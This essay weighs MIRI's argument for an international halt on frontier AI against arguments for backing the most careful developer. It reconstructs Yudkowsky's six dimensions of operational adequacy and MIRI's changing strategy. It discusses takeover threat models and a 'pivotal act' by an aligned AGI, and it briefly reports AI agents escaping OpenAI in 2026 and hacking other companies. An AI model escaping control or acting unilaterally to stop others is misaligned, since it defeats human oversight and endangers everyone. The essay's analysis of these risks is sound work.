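# When no AI developer is adequate: the case for an international halt and the case for backing the most careful developer

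## What an adequate AGI project would need

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, works to prevent human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff believe that no company or government now building such AI is fit to do so, and they call for an international ban. Others share much of this worry and agree that every developer falls short, but they argue that some are less careless than others, so it makes sense to back the most careful one and press all of them to improve. Both positions depend on an idea of what a fit developer would be like. MIRI's most detailed account of that idea dates from 2017, when the institute still thought such a developer might emerge.

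Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, he realised within about three years that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute began working on it. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

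Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this definition and warns that other authors define the term differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves the term for systems more capable than large organisations of people. MIRI's researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because a machine with human-level skills would keep a computer's speed and memory and could work on improving itself. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

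A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's 2025 transparency law defines the term by computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly adaptable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law's test measures only size, while Yudkowsky's covers who runs the organisation, what its people understand and how well they keep secrets.

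### The six dimensions

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the organization's senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner than before, partly because AI research was drawing more money and excitement. Yudkowsky had been complaining that there was "no good guy group in AGI", no project that a researcher who cared about the common good could join. In November 2017 an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like, and he wrote an informal answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published it on the forum LessWrong on 30 May 2022. In the comments on Yudkowsky's (2022) post, Bensinger explained that staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with, so they released the original almost unedited, with reminders of its date throughout.

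The researcher also asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would be on each dimension. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to divide things sharply into "not adequate" and "adequate", but that he would answer in the spirit of the question. His scale runs from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with an occasional "excellent" above that. "Improving" is still a failing grade, and at one point he describes it as inadequate.

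Trustworthy command concerns who holds legal and practical control over a project's code and ideas, and over the AGI itself once it runs. A project is improving if a contract takes that control away from the board and gives it to a research group that understands alignment. It is adequate only when nobody needs protection from the board. Everyone in the chain of command, every board member included, grasps how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not even object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks ready, in case it suddenly tried to release the AI as open source. Yudkowsky had a case in mind. As of December 2015, he wrote, Elon Musk had apparently wanted to open-source superhumanly capable AI, and if Musk could sway a majority of OpenAI's board, OpenAI did not earn even the token grade. (Musk left that board in February 2018.)

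Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries inside the project by default. At the token grade, as Yudkowsky describes it, nobody has to publish an obviously dangerous result, but somebody always objects that another group will publish something similar in six months, and suspects anyone who holds back of self-importance. At an improving project, some of the staff understand why certain code and lessons must not reach the wider field, and they work in a closed group with the leadership's approval. At an adequate project, everybody understands and agrees, and people learn only what their own work requires.

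Operational security protects the project from theft by outsiders, while closure covers what staff give away. At the improving grade, the project encrypts its files and the people in the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements, which would stop an amateur thief. The adequate grade would stop a major government from quietly taking the code as a matter of routine. It requires the project to screen all its members as a government screens people for security clearance, and to run the AGI on machines with no network connection in a guarded room, rather than on Amazon's cloud.

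Common good commitment concerns what the project's people would do with an AGI that worked. Even in a project rated "improving", leaders and staff openly favour being nice to people and would release a cure for cancer if they had one. An "adequate" project also needs humility. In the long run, it commits itself to something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought harder. In the short run, its members put not destroying humanity first and do not carry out every idea that seems good to them. Yudkowsky wrote that if Google or Facebook had consistently thought this way, they would have worried much earlier about what social media does to people's thinking.

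Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer". At a project that is improving but not yet adequate, the safety group's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong, and the leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. An adequate project has realised that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead has already shown the ability to invent deep new safety measures, and has practically unlimited authority to impose them. The staff have written down the assumptions on which the AGI's safety depends and keep checking whether they are true. They aim for the least capable AGI that could do the job. Yudkowsky advised anyone who insisted on attempting this from scratch to start by talking to a brilliant computer security researcher, not a brilliant machine learning researcher, presumably because security researchers spend their careers looking for the one assumption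 that fails.

The last dimension is resources. An improving project has people on the level of Facebook's AI lab in 2017. It can reach an unusual goal a year or more ahead of the field if it concentrates on it, so long as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, does not decide to do it first. An adequate project has a two-year lead on everyone, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried. Yudkowsky named DeepMind as the obvious candidate. The two-year lead is not quite consistent with his opening summary, which requires only a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors.

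### Why a project needs all six

A high grade on one dimension does not make up for a low grade on another. OpenAI in 2017 had enough money and talent to attract more of both, yet Yudkowsky would have given it the "token" grade for resources only if it were adequate on the other five dimensions. Merging projects does not help either. If a project with "adequate" closure joins one with "improving" closure, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, which is how the "improving" grade is defined. If a project that screens its employees merges with one that only has them sign agreements, the combined project has unscreened employees.

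These requirements are strict because of the scenario Yudkowsky considered most likely. In it, a project builds an AGI and then needs at least a year before it can trust the system with even one minimal task, making sure nobody else destroys the world soon afterwards. During that year, anyone with a copy of the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and cause the catastrophe. A rival who learned only the key ideas could build a dangerous version with perhaps a tenth of the labour. The project therefore depends on keeping its lead, which a talkative researcher, a foreign spy or a panicking board could quickly end. Even if it keeps its lead for the year, it will fail if nobody on the project can do deep alignment work.

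A commitment to the common good matters most if the project succeeds at everything else. Yudkowsky expected the first working AGI to be too weak to defend anyone against a real superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AGI project very closely. They would in effect hold a veto over whatever humanity later did with the technology. He thought the wrong people in that position could permanently lose most of what makes the future worth having.

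The reliability of this standard depends a good deal on who applies it. Nobody can check for an alignment mindset the way an inspector could check whether the servers have a network connection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people with only ordinary caution may not be able to recognise the level above their own, and that he had no clear instructions for improvement that did not depend on particular people. In 2017 he thought success on this dimension essentially required trusting himself or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, though he would not wholly rule out a project with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in technical command. A reader who doubts Yudkowsky's and Soares's judgement has less reason to accept the verdict that nobody qualifies. The dangerous year is also Yudkowsky's estimate, and a project that needed only a few weeks could manage with weaker security.

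He sorted projects into adequate and inadequate, and he judged the laboratories of the day inadequate, but he was still willing to say which was closer to adequate. He rated OpenAI's safety research as significantly better than DeepMind's, though still, as far as he knew, inapplicable to serious AGI, and he placed OpenAI further behind on several of the dimensions. He guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind formed a closed group under trustworthy command, tightened its security and somehow acquired the right mindset within that group. At that point, his "logistic success curve" would start to rise from near zero.

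### The adequate project in MIRI's 2017 strategy

In a fundraising appeal on 1 December 2017, MIRI (2017) published the larger plan that such a project was part of. Its staff worked backward from the future they wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before.

MIRI reasoned backward from the goal of a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what that future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out without haste. That period cannot begin while the next AGI project might cause a catastrophe, so somebody must first end what MIRI called the acute risk period. This requires some powerful technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The AGI should be a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities those tasks require, because each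 additional capability makes alignment harder.

According to MIRI, the developer would have to be an operationally adequate project with a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. The appeal lists seven requirements to Yudkowsky's six dimensions because it counts security mindset and heavy priority for alignment work separately. MIRI added a technical condition. The developers would have to understand their system's internals well enough to explain how it divides up and solves problems and to check every basic assumption behind its safety. They would also have to reject any modification that made the system harder to understand. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to let developers gain this understanding after the fact without delays of several years. It therefore aimed its own research at helping developers choose, from the start, designs that people could understand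 and align.

MIRI's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two misreadings of the plan. At least two people thought the steps were MIRI's own programme for building an AGI, when they described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, with others building the AGI. At least two more read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", as though developers could do the least possible safety work and then deploy. MIRI meant that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities as low as the task allowed. On this view, a good plan still works or fails safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended.

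Somebody has to keep every other developer from causing a catastrophe, and under the plan, MIRI expected whoever first built a safe AGI to do it with the AGI's help. A project could not do this if it was too slow or lost control of its code, however careful or fast it was otherwise. This is why MIRI set such a high standard and wanted a long lead as well as caution.

MIRI's staff did not believe that any existing project met the conditions, "though we see various ways that projects could reach this threshold". Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in an unpublished answer written within weeks of the appeal, where he wrote that either OpenAI or DeepMind would need a "miracle" to have a chance at alignment.

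### A global project, but no ban

In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky was answering a question about which projects would be worth joining. His remedy for bad projects was to start a better one, and he did not call for a ban. He wrote that with a great deal of money, he would probably start by founding a separate organisation with the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening.

The closest he came to international action was an extra grade for resources, above "excellent", which he labelled "unrealistic". It describes a single global Manhattan Project with orders of magnitude more computing power and research labour than anyone else, in which something prevents rivals from starting and the project can take ten or more extra years to get alignment right. He said this belonged in a more competent civilisation than ours and told readers not to attempt it. He argued that nobody in the actual world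 could give such a project trustworthy command, the right mindset and a real commitment to the common good, so the attempt would only create a more dangerous competitor. If that competitor did align its AGI, the people likely to be in charge might use it to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, which he regarded as plausibly much worse than extinction. He gave Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and the United Nations Security Council as examples of who should not control such an AGI.

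He was nearly as wary of approaching governments on a smaller scale. A project protected by a state that understood the danger, say Iceland, would earn the top grade for command, but he thought trying to arrange one would probably make things worse. He also could not see how pursuing military-grade security would avoid backfiring.

These warnings concern governments that build or shelter an AGI project. Under a ban, governments would agree that nobody builds one, so Yudkowsky's 2017 argument does not by itself count against a ban. But he then had very little faith in what states would do once they took an interest, and MIRI now asks a great deal of them.

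People have drawn two conflicting conclusions about what to do while no adequate project exists. MIRI holds that "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment, and MIRI (2025) adds that stopping the race will require international coordination. It wants a halt, meaning an enforced international ban on training and research that advance AI towards superintelligence. Others expect somebody to keep building AI whether or not anyone is fit to. They therefore judge a developer by its relative adequacy, meaning how it compares with the others that would build AI in its place, and conclude that people should support the most careful developer while pressing all developers to do better.

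## MIRI's argument from the missing project to a halt

In 2017 MIRI thought no project was fit to build AGI but hoped one would become fit. By 2024 it wanted governments to stop everyone from trying. Its opinion of the developers had hardly changed, but it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and was slightly more hopeful that governments might act.

### From a better project to a ban

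MIRI began an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from a group of invited, mostly anonymous people. One asked whether his outlook was so grim mainly because of technical difficulties or because of the difficulty of getting people to coordinate. He answered that it was mainly the technical difficulties. He said a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later, and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem,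 since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do that. He therefore considered the problem technical "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination."

The participant had a point, because whether the obstacle counts as technical or social depends on which of the two a person treats as fixed. Yudkowsky treated the limits of human cooperation as more or less fixed, so he thought any remaining hope had to come from research.

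Another participant suggested making the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky thought this might cause a delay of three months, or two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He expected officials to use the fear to argue that the government should build its own AGI first. Instead, he wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries secret, even from most of their colleagues, without losing pay or promotion. He also would have liked to work with about five particular people at Anthropic on a project closed off from the rest of the company.

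In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky advised anyone who would rather not destroy the world to consider joining forces with Demis Hassabis, or with whoever else was in the lead, if that person seemed to share the preference. "Don't be too picky here," he wrote, reasoning that a world that ended a year later was still better than one that ended at once. So even at his most pessimistic, he thought it mattered somewhat which developer was ahead.

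In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In one item he explained why people cannot simply decide not to build it. AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Yudkowsky mentioned that exception in passing, and it is close to what MIRI now recommends. At the time he still hoped, as in the 2017 plan, that an aligned AGI would stop everybody else, which he called a "pivotal act". In a comment that year on Yudkowsky's post about the six dimensions, Bensinger similarly wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be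 doing, although Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped spending their own time on it.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. He wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to reduce the risk of such runs. He admitted that he would consider it a miracle if governments ever adopted such a policy.

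Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained why the institute had changed its mind in its January 2024 strategy update. Until recently, its staff had put much more hope in solutions that relied on aligned AI than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, which made it easier to believe that dangerous AGI needed few further discoveries. The public and policymakers also took the risk more seriously than the staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely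 they thought doomsday was.

MIRI therefore made policy its first aim, pursued it through public communication, and gave research a lower priority. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose one later. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save anyone, "but all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

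MIRI has kept to this conclusion since. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it wanted to stop frontier development "for a very long time". In its communications strategy the following month, it said that only a worldwide shutdown would be enough, and in December MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research internationally. Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to a general audience in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Two months later, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. By August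 2026, MIRI's home page opened with the claim that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

### What MIRI asks of a single developer

In 2021 Yudkowsky could say exactly what he wanted from DeepMind, but MIRI now addresses its requests to governments and voters. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, quoted a statement by Anthropic that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It then told readers that it was an excellent time to contact their political representatives and ask for an international halt, but made no request to Anthropic.

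MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft treaty likewise places the duties on states, so a company would have to stop because its government had signed. Neither the summary nor the newsletter contains advice for a company that intends to continue in the meantime, or a request that one company stop alone. MIRI's general call to stop AI development presumably applies to developers individually as well as collectively. But for a manager at Anthropic deciding which safeguard to improve first, Yudkowsky's 2017 grades would be more useful than either text.

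This may be a choice about where a small institute can do the most good. It also fits MIRI's view of half measures. Bensinger said in 2023 that, as he understood Yudkowsky, the "token" and "improving" grades both mean that everyone dies. Someone who believes that has little reason to help a company move from "token" to "improving".

### The argument in six premises

The following reconstruction of MIRI's argument is the author's own, and so are the wording and the numbering.

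1. A project that falls short of operational adequacy will almost certainly fail to align a superintelligence.
2. No existing project is operationally adequate.
3. Nobody can bring a project up to the standard, or found a new one that meets it, in time.
4. If a project builds a superintelligence and fails to align it, everyone dies, no matter who built it.
5. If one developer withdraws, the others carry on.
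6. A halt has a better chance of preventing this than any alternative.

The conclusion is that people who want humanity to survive should work for a halt.

The first premise is the threshold view that care below a high minimum leaves the chance of catastrophe almost unchanged. MIRI's best support for it is that developers have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. Engineers normally make a technology safe by correcting it after failures, so a moderately careful company eventually succeeds. But if the first serious failure kills everyone, the company can't correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the whole field of AGI research would shut down tomorrow if people held it even to the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars.

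Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky gives a project a substantial chance if it is adequate on all six dimensions at once and a tiny one if it falls short on any. He added that Yudkowsky does not necessarily think he can give meaningful probabilities that distinguish "degrees of deadness" below that level. This makes the premise slightly weaker than it first sounds, because inadequate projects could have different chances even if he cannot tell them apart. The difference between a 1 per cent chance and a 3 per cent chance would matter a great deal for eight billion people.

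Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that existing projects fall short, and the events of 2026 have made it harder to dispute. In a review of the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation had been much worse than OpenAI had implied. Under Yudkowsky's 2017 security standard, an AGI would have had no network connection through which to escape.

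MIRI bases its claim that nobody can produce an adequate project in time on its own experience and its forecasts. It worked on alignment for about twenty years and says its efforts failed to prevent the emergency. In the autumn of 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. By 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI was still two decades away.

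This evidence concerns how fast alignment research moves and how soon AGI may arrive. It does not show that a company cannot reform itself. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky described the small, closed, trustworthy team he wanted to work with. A participant said this did not sound impossible, since finding five suitable people seemed feasible, money could buy the computing power, and DeepMind and OpenAI already kept some of their work unpublished. When somebody proposed Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, Yudkowsky said he had not ruled it out, though it had yet to show that it could build anything as advanced as GPT-3. Five trusted people are far from an adequate project, but at that point Yudkowsky objected only that nobody had set up such a team. He did not argue that nobody could.

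The fourth premise, that failure kills everyone regardless of who fails, is in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It rests on MIRI's technical case that nobody can control a superintelligence with present methods, so the builder's nationality and motives make no difference. That case also weakens Yudkowsky's 2017 worry about the wrong people controlling an aligned AGI. If nobody can align an AGI, nobody can misuse one in that way, and a project's commitment to the common good matters much less than he supposed.

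Bensinger's argument needs only the modest claim that other developers will carry on if one stops. If fifty random large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, he wrote, at least one of them would. If each of the fifty had a 95 per cent chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all of them held back would be about 8 per cent. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and restraint by a few leaders could either become the norm or encourage a rival to rush ahead. In 2021 Yudkowsky could imagine Anthropic reaching AGI and choosing not to run it at full power. He thought this would change little, because within two years Facebook, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies would have the technology too.

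The last premise is a comparison, so a halt needs only better odds than the other plans, not good odds. MIRI's governance researchers examined four ways governments might respond to advancing AI, and MIRI reports that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That finding concerns how safe the world would be if governments adopted a halt, but there could still be almost no chance that they would.

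MIRI's strongest evidence that governments could manage a halt is about chips. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to buy significant time, and that nobody would come near such an effort before the world ended. He later became somewhat more optimistic after hearing an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. The world has only one supply chain for advanced chips, and it runs through a single manufacturer of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML, so governments might be able to lock down AI chips with a level of cooperation closer to the First World War's. MIRI built its draft treaty around this bottleneck. In 2022 Yudkowsky had ruled out a halt because of the spread of chips, so Shulman's argument removes a large part of that objection.

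Not all of MIRI's staff accepted the comparison. In a footnote to the 2024 strategy update, one of them expected that persuading decision-makers in the laboratories and building a scientific consensus would have more impact than hoping for much regulation within one to three years. A reader commented that MIRI would probably fail to gain political influence and only discourage people from technical research. If that reader is right, the campaign makes one of the alternatives less likely to work, and the comparison should include that harm.

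### Why the missing project is not enough

The lack of an adequate project does not by itself imply that anyone should seek a halt, as MIRI's own history shows. In 2017 MIRI and Yudkowsky both judged every project inadequate, and they responded by thinking about how to get a better one. That was consistent, because they thought somebody might still build an adequate project in time.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had largely given up that hope. He also believed that failure would be fatal and that others would continue if one developer stopped. Yet he did not call for a halt, because he thought it was unachievable. Instead, he told people to put themselves in a position to benefit from an unexpected breakthrough. He accepted something close to the first five premises and rejected the sixth. In 2023 and 2024, MIRI raised its estimate of what governments might do and lowered its already low estimate of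 what researchers might do.

One can also accept that every developer is unfit and still reject a halt. Someone who thinks that unfit developers have a moderate chance of success, and that each improvement in care raises it, has a reason to back the best of them. Someone else may expect a failed attempt to cause a terrible but limited accident, from which governments and companies would learn. In that case, ordinary regulation might be enough.

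The argument therefore depends mainly on four premises, which are that the threshold for adequacy is strict, that no developer can meet it in time, that failure would be fatal, and that a halt offers more hope than the alternatives. The first three depend heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is extremely hard, partial care is nearly useless, no reform comes soon enough, and a single failure is fatal. Bensinger made this point in 2023 in reply to people who thought that MIRI's pessimism was really about human folly. He argued that the pessimism requires strong claims about how hard it is to align AGI and to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. It requires only weak claims about society, such as that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to the size and strangeness of a problem.

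The philosopher Stefan Schubert objected that any prediction of the outcome must give heavy weight to how society responds. He counted only one of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting ruin as being about that response, and the other nine as being about the nature of AI systems. One could extend the objection and argue that nobody should be nearly certain of doom, because the outcome depends on what people do and nobody knows what they will do. Bensinger agreed that there was a tension, and called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought the necessary response was so large, and so unlike anything civilisation had done before, that one could reasonably bet against it without knowing the details.

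This supports the first five premises but creates a problem for the sixth. A halt is a very large and unusual response, so anyone who confidently bets against civilisation managing such things can bet against a halt too, as Bourgon more or less did. MIRI's argument therefore requires the prospects for alignment to be even worse than those for a halt, so it depends on technical pessimism even where the subject appears to be politics.

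Extreme pessimism also makes a halt harder to defend, because a halt has to do more than delay the catastrophe. Bensinger wrote that public panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty with amazing luck, and that he would still very much expect a catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that humanity could solve alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. A halt can provide the time but not the attempts, and he regarded having to succeed on the first critical try as a grave threat even with no time limit. He and Soares answer that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence at all. They want humanity to use the time to enhance human minds, for example by copying them into computers, and to let the resulting smarter people do the work. This adds another technology that has to succeed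 before the halt can end well.

### What the organisational premise adds

If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a company with a wise board, loyal staff and unbreakable security would have no method to apply. Yudkowsky made this point in 2021 when a participant asked why a few coordinated projects could not build an aligned AGI and use it to prevent the catastrophe. He answered that the technical problem was too hard to solve in the two years before somebody else built an unaligned AGI. For anyone who accepts this, the poor quality of the existing companies adds little to the reasons for expecting them to fail.

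The lack of an adequate project makes it less sensible to wait for a breakthrough. Even if somebody had an idea next year that made alignment feasible, Yudkowsky expected that somebody would still have to carry out the work over a long period, in secret, on a system that was dangerous throughout. He thought this would probably require a closed project of trustworthy people, and he could not see one. He pictured a company in which 150 people all know the key ideas. Some of them would chat over a beer with outsiders, and some would copy the code once the danger became obvious.

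Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of anyone finding a workable alignment method in time, and a 10 per cent chance that some project could use it if they did. Humanity's overall chance by this route is then 0.2 per cent. A perfect organisation would raise it to 2 per cent, which is ten times better but still dreadful. If the chance of finding a method were 60 per cent, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 6 per cent to 60. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly hard would therefore expect a perfect organisation to add 54 percentage points, thirty times the 1.8 points expected by someone who thinks it nearly hopeless.

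Multiplying the two factors makes them look more separate than they are. A project that scored well on alignment mindset, one of Yudkowsky's six dimensions, would be more likely to find the method. MIRI's claim that no project is adequate partly means that no project has people who can do the technical work. That part of the organisational premise repeats the technical pessimism, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second, independent reason for a halt.

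### The argument without the technical pessimism

Suppose instead that alignment is difficult but manageable, and that a careful project with a two-year lead would probably succeed. The main danger would then be the faults of the actual developers, since a leak or a hurried launch could waste a good chance of success. Yudkowsky's six dimensions would be most useful in roughly this situation. But raising security or replacing a bad board would then save the world in a noticeable fraction of cases. Even a partly reformed company would have some chance of success, and there would probably be more time to reform it. It would be hard to defend the strict threshold, or the claim that nobody can bring a project up to the standard.

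MIRI's case that a halt would last would also be weaker. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some state might be reckless enough to build AI if its leaders believed there was a 95 per cent chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The page argues that these are not the real odds, and that leaders who understood the real ones would keep to a treaty because they do not want to die. A coalition of frightened powers could deter any leader who remained unconvinced, by force if necessary. A stable halt therefore requires many of the world's leaders to share MIRI's technical pessimism, in addition to that pessimism being correct.

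MIRI is trying to spread that belief, with uncertain results. In November 2026, a LessWrong user described a new MIRI advertising campaign with a video for cinemas (rcc, 2026, *rcc's Shortform*). The user complained that neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the video told viewers extinction is bad, which they already knew, without arguing why superintelligence would threaten everything people love.

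Someone who rejects MIRI's pessimism can still want a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues also wrote their treaty to prevent misuse by malicious actors and instability between states, which would remain dangers even if alignment were feasible. Bourgon promoted the advertising campaign with an argument from consent, saying that the public had never accepted the dangers of the companies' race to superintelligence. That complaint would hold if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, and arguably even if it were 1 per cent.

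Those reasons do not require a standard that every developer fails or a belief that partial care is useless, but they do allow for trade-offs. Someone who puts the risk from the most careful developer at 10 per cent has to ask how likely a halt is, how long it would last, and how much the risk would rise if that developer dropped out and a careless one replaced it. MIRI can skip these questions only because it thinks either developer would almost certainly kill everyone.

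## The case for backing the most careful developer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a halt and thinks careful developers can make the risk from AI very small. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would welcome a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. In autumn 2026, both argued that careful companies should keep building AI while others are racing to build it. Their reasons differ, which affects what a supporter of such a company ought to do for it.

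### Amodei's reasons for building

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a dilemma that Amodei says has occupied Anthropic since its founding. If careful people refuse to build AI, humanity either goes without the benefits or gets the technology from authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety. Amodei expects enormous benefits and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable shortly afterwards.

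Backing the most careful developer makes sense only if careful building changes the outcome. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it does. He wrote that builders and governments can change the odds of disaster, which some people picture as fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice." A terrorist's chance of getting help with a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone holds the model back when something looks wrong.

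On this graded view, each improvement in care lowers the risk by a worthwhile amount. MIRI would answer that the risk is nearly the same for any company likely to exist, because none will reach the threshold. Amodei's examples do not settle the disagreement. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens clearly reduces the misuse of today's models, but it does not show how much ordinary care would help with a superintelligence.

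Amodei also assumes that others will build AI if Anthropic does not. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The argument depends most on that belief. If superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, a careful company would gain nothing by building it before a careless one. Amodei accepts this, and writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

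So Amodei and MIRI agree on what Anthropic should do if MIRI is right about alignment. But the promise is of little use to outsiders, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and people who have spent years building a company are slow to conclude that they should close it. A list of experimental results that would change their minds would be more useful.

Anthropic cannot prevent an accident at another company just by being careful itself. Amodei therefore hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices spread from one developer to the rest. He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the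 companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He admits that the plan contains a conflict, because the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that company also speeds up the whole field. By September he was worried enough about the speed to propose pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

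Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had defended a version of the graded view in a March 2023 post called *Success without dignity*. The title alludes to Yudkowsky, who had written a year earlier that humanity would not solve alignment and should aim to die with dignity. Karnofsky thought people had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment hardly grew and had no great insights. With fairly obvious precautions, he thought, developers might align systems of roughly human ability, then use many copies of them for further alignment work and for defence against other people's AI. He argued that extra effort is especially valuable when things could go either way. He joined Anthropic in 2025, which suggests that he still held this view, although he is also married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

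### Alexander's order of plans

In his October 2026 post *Against SURA*, Alexander uses his own abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with the post but tries to summarise it in terms Alexander would accept, quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). SURA applies to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. The companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should resign, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors. The countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on.

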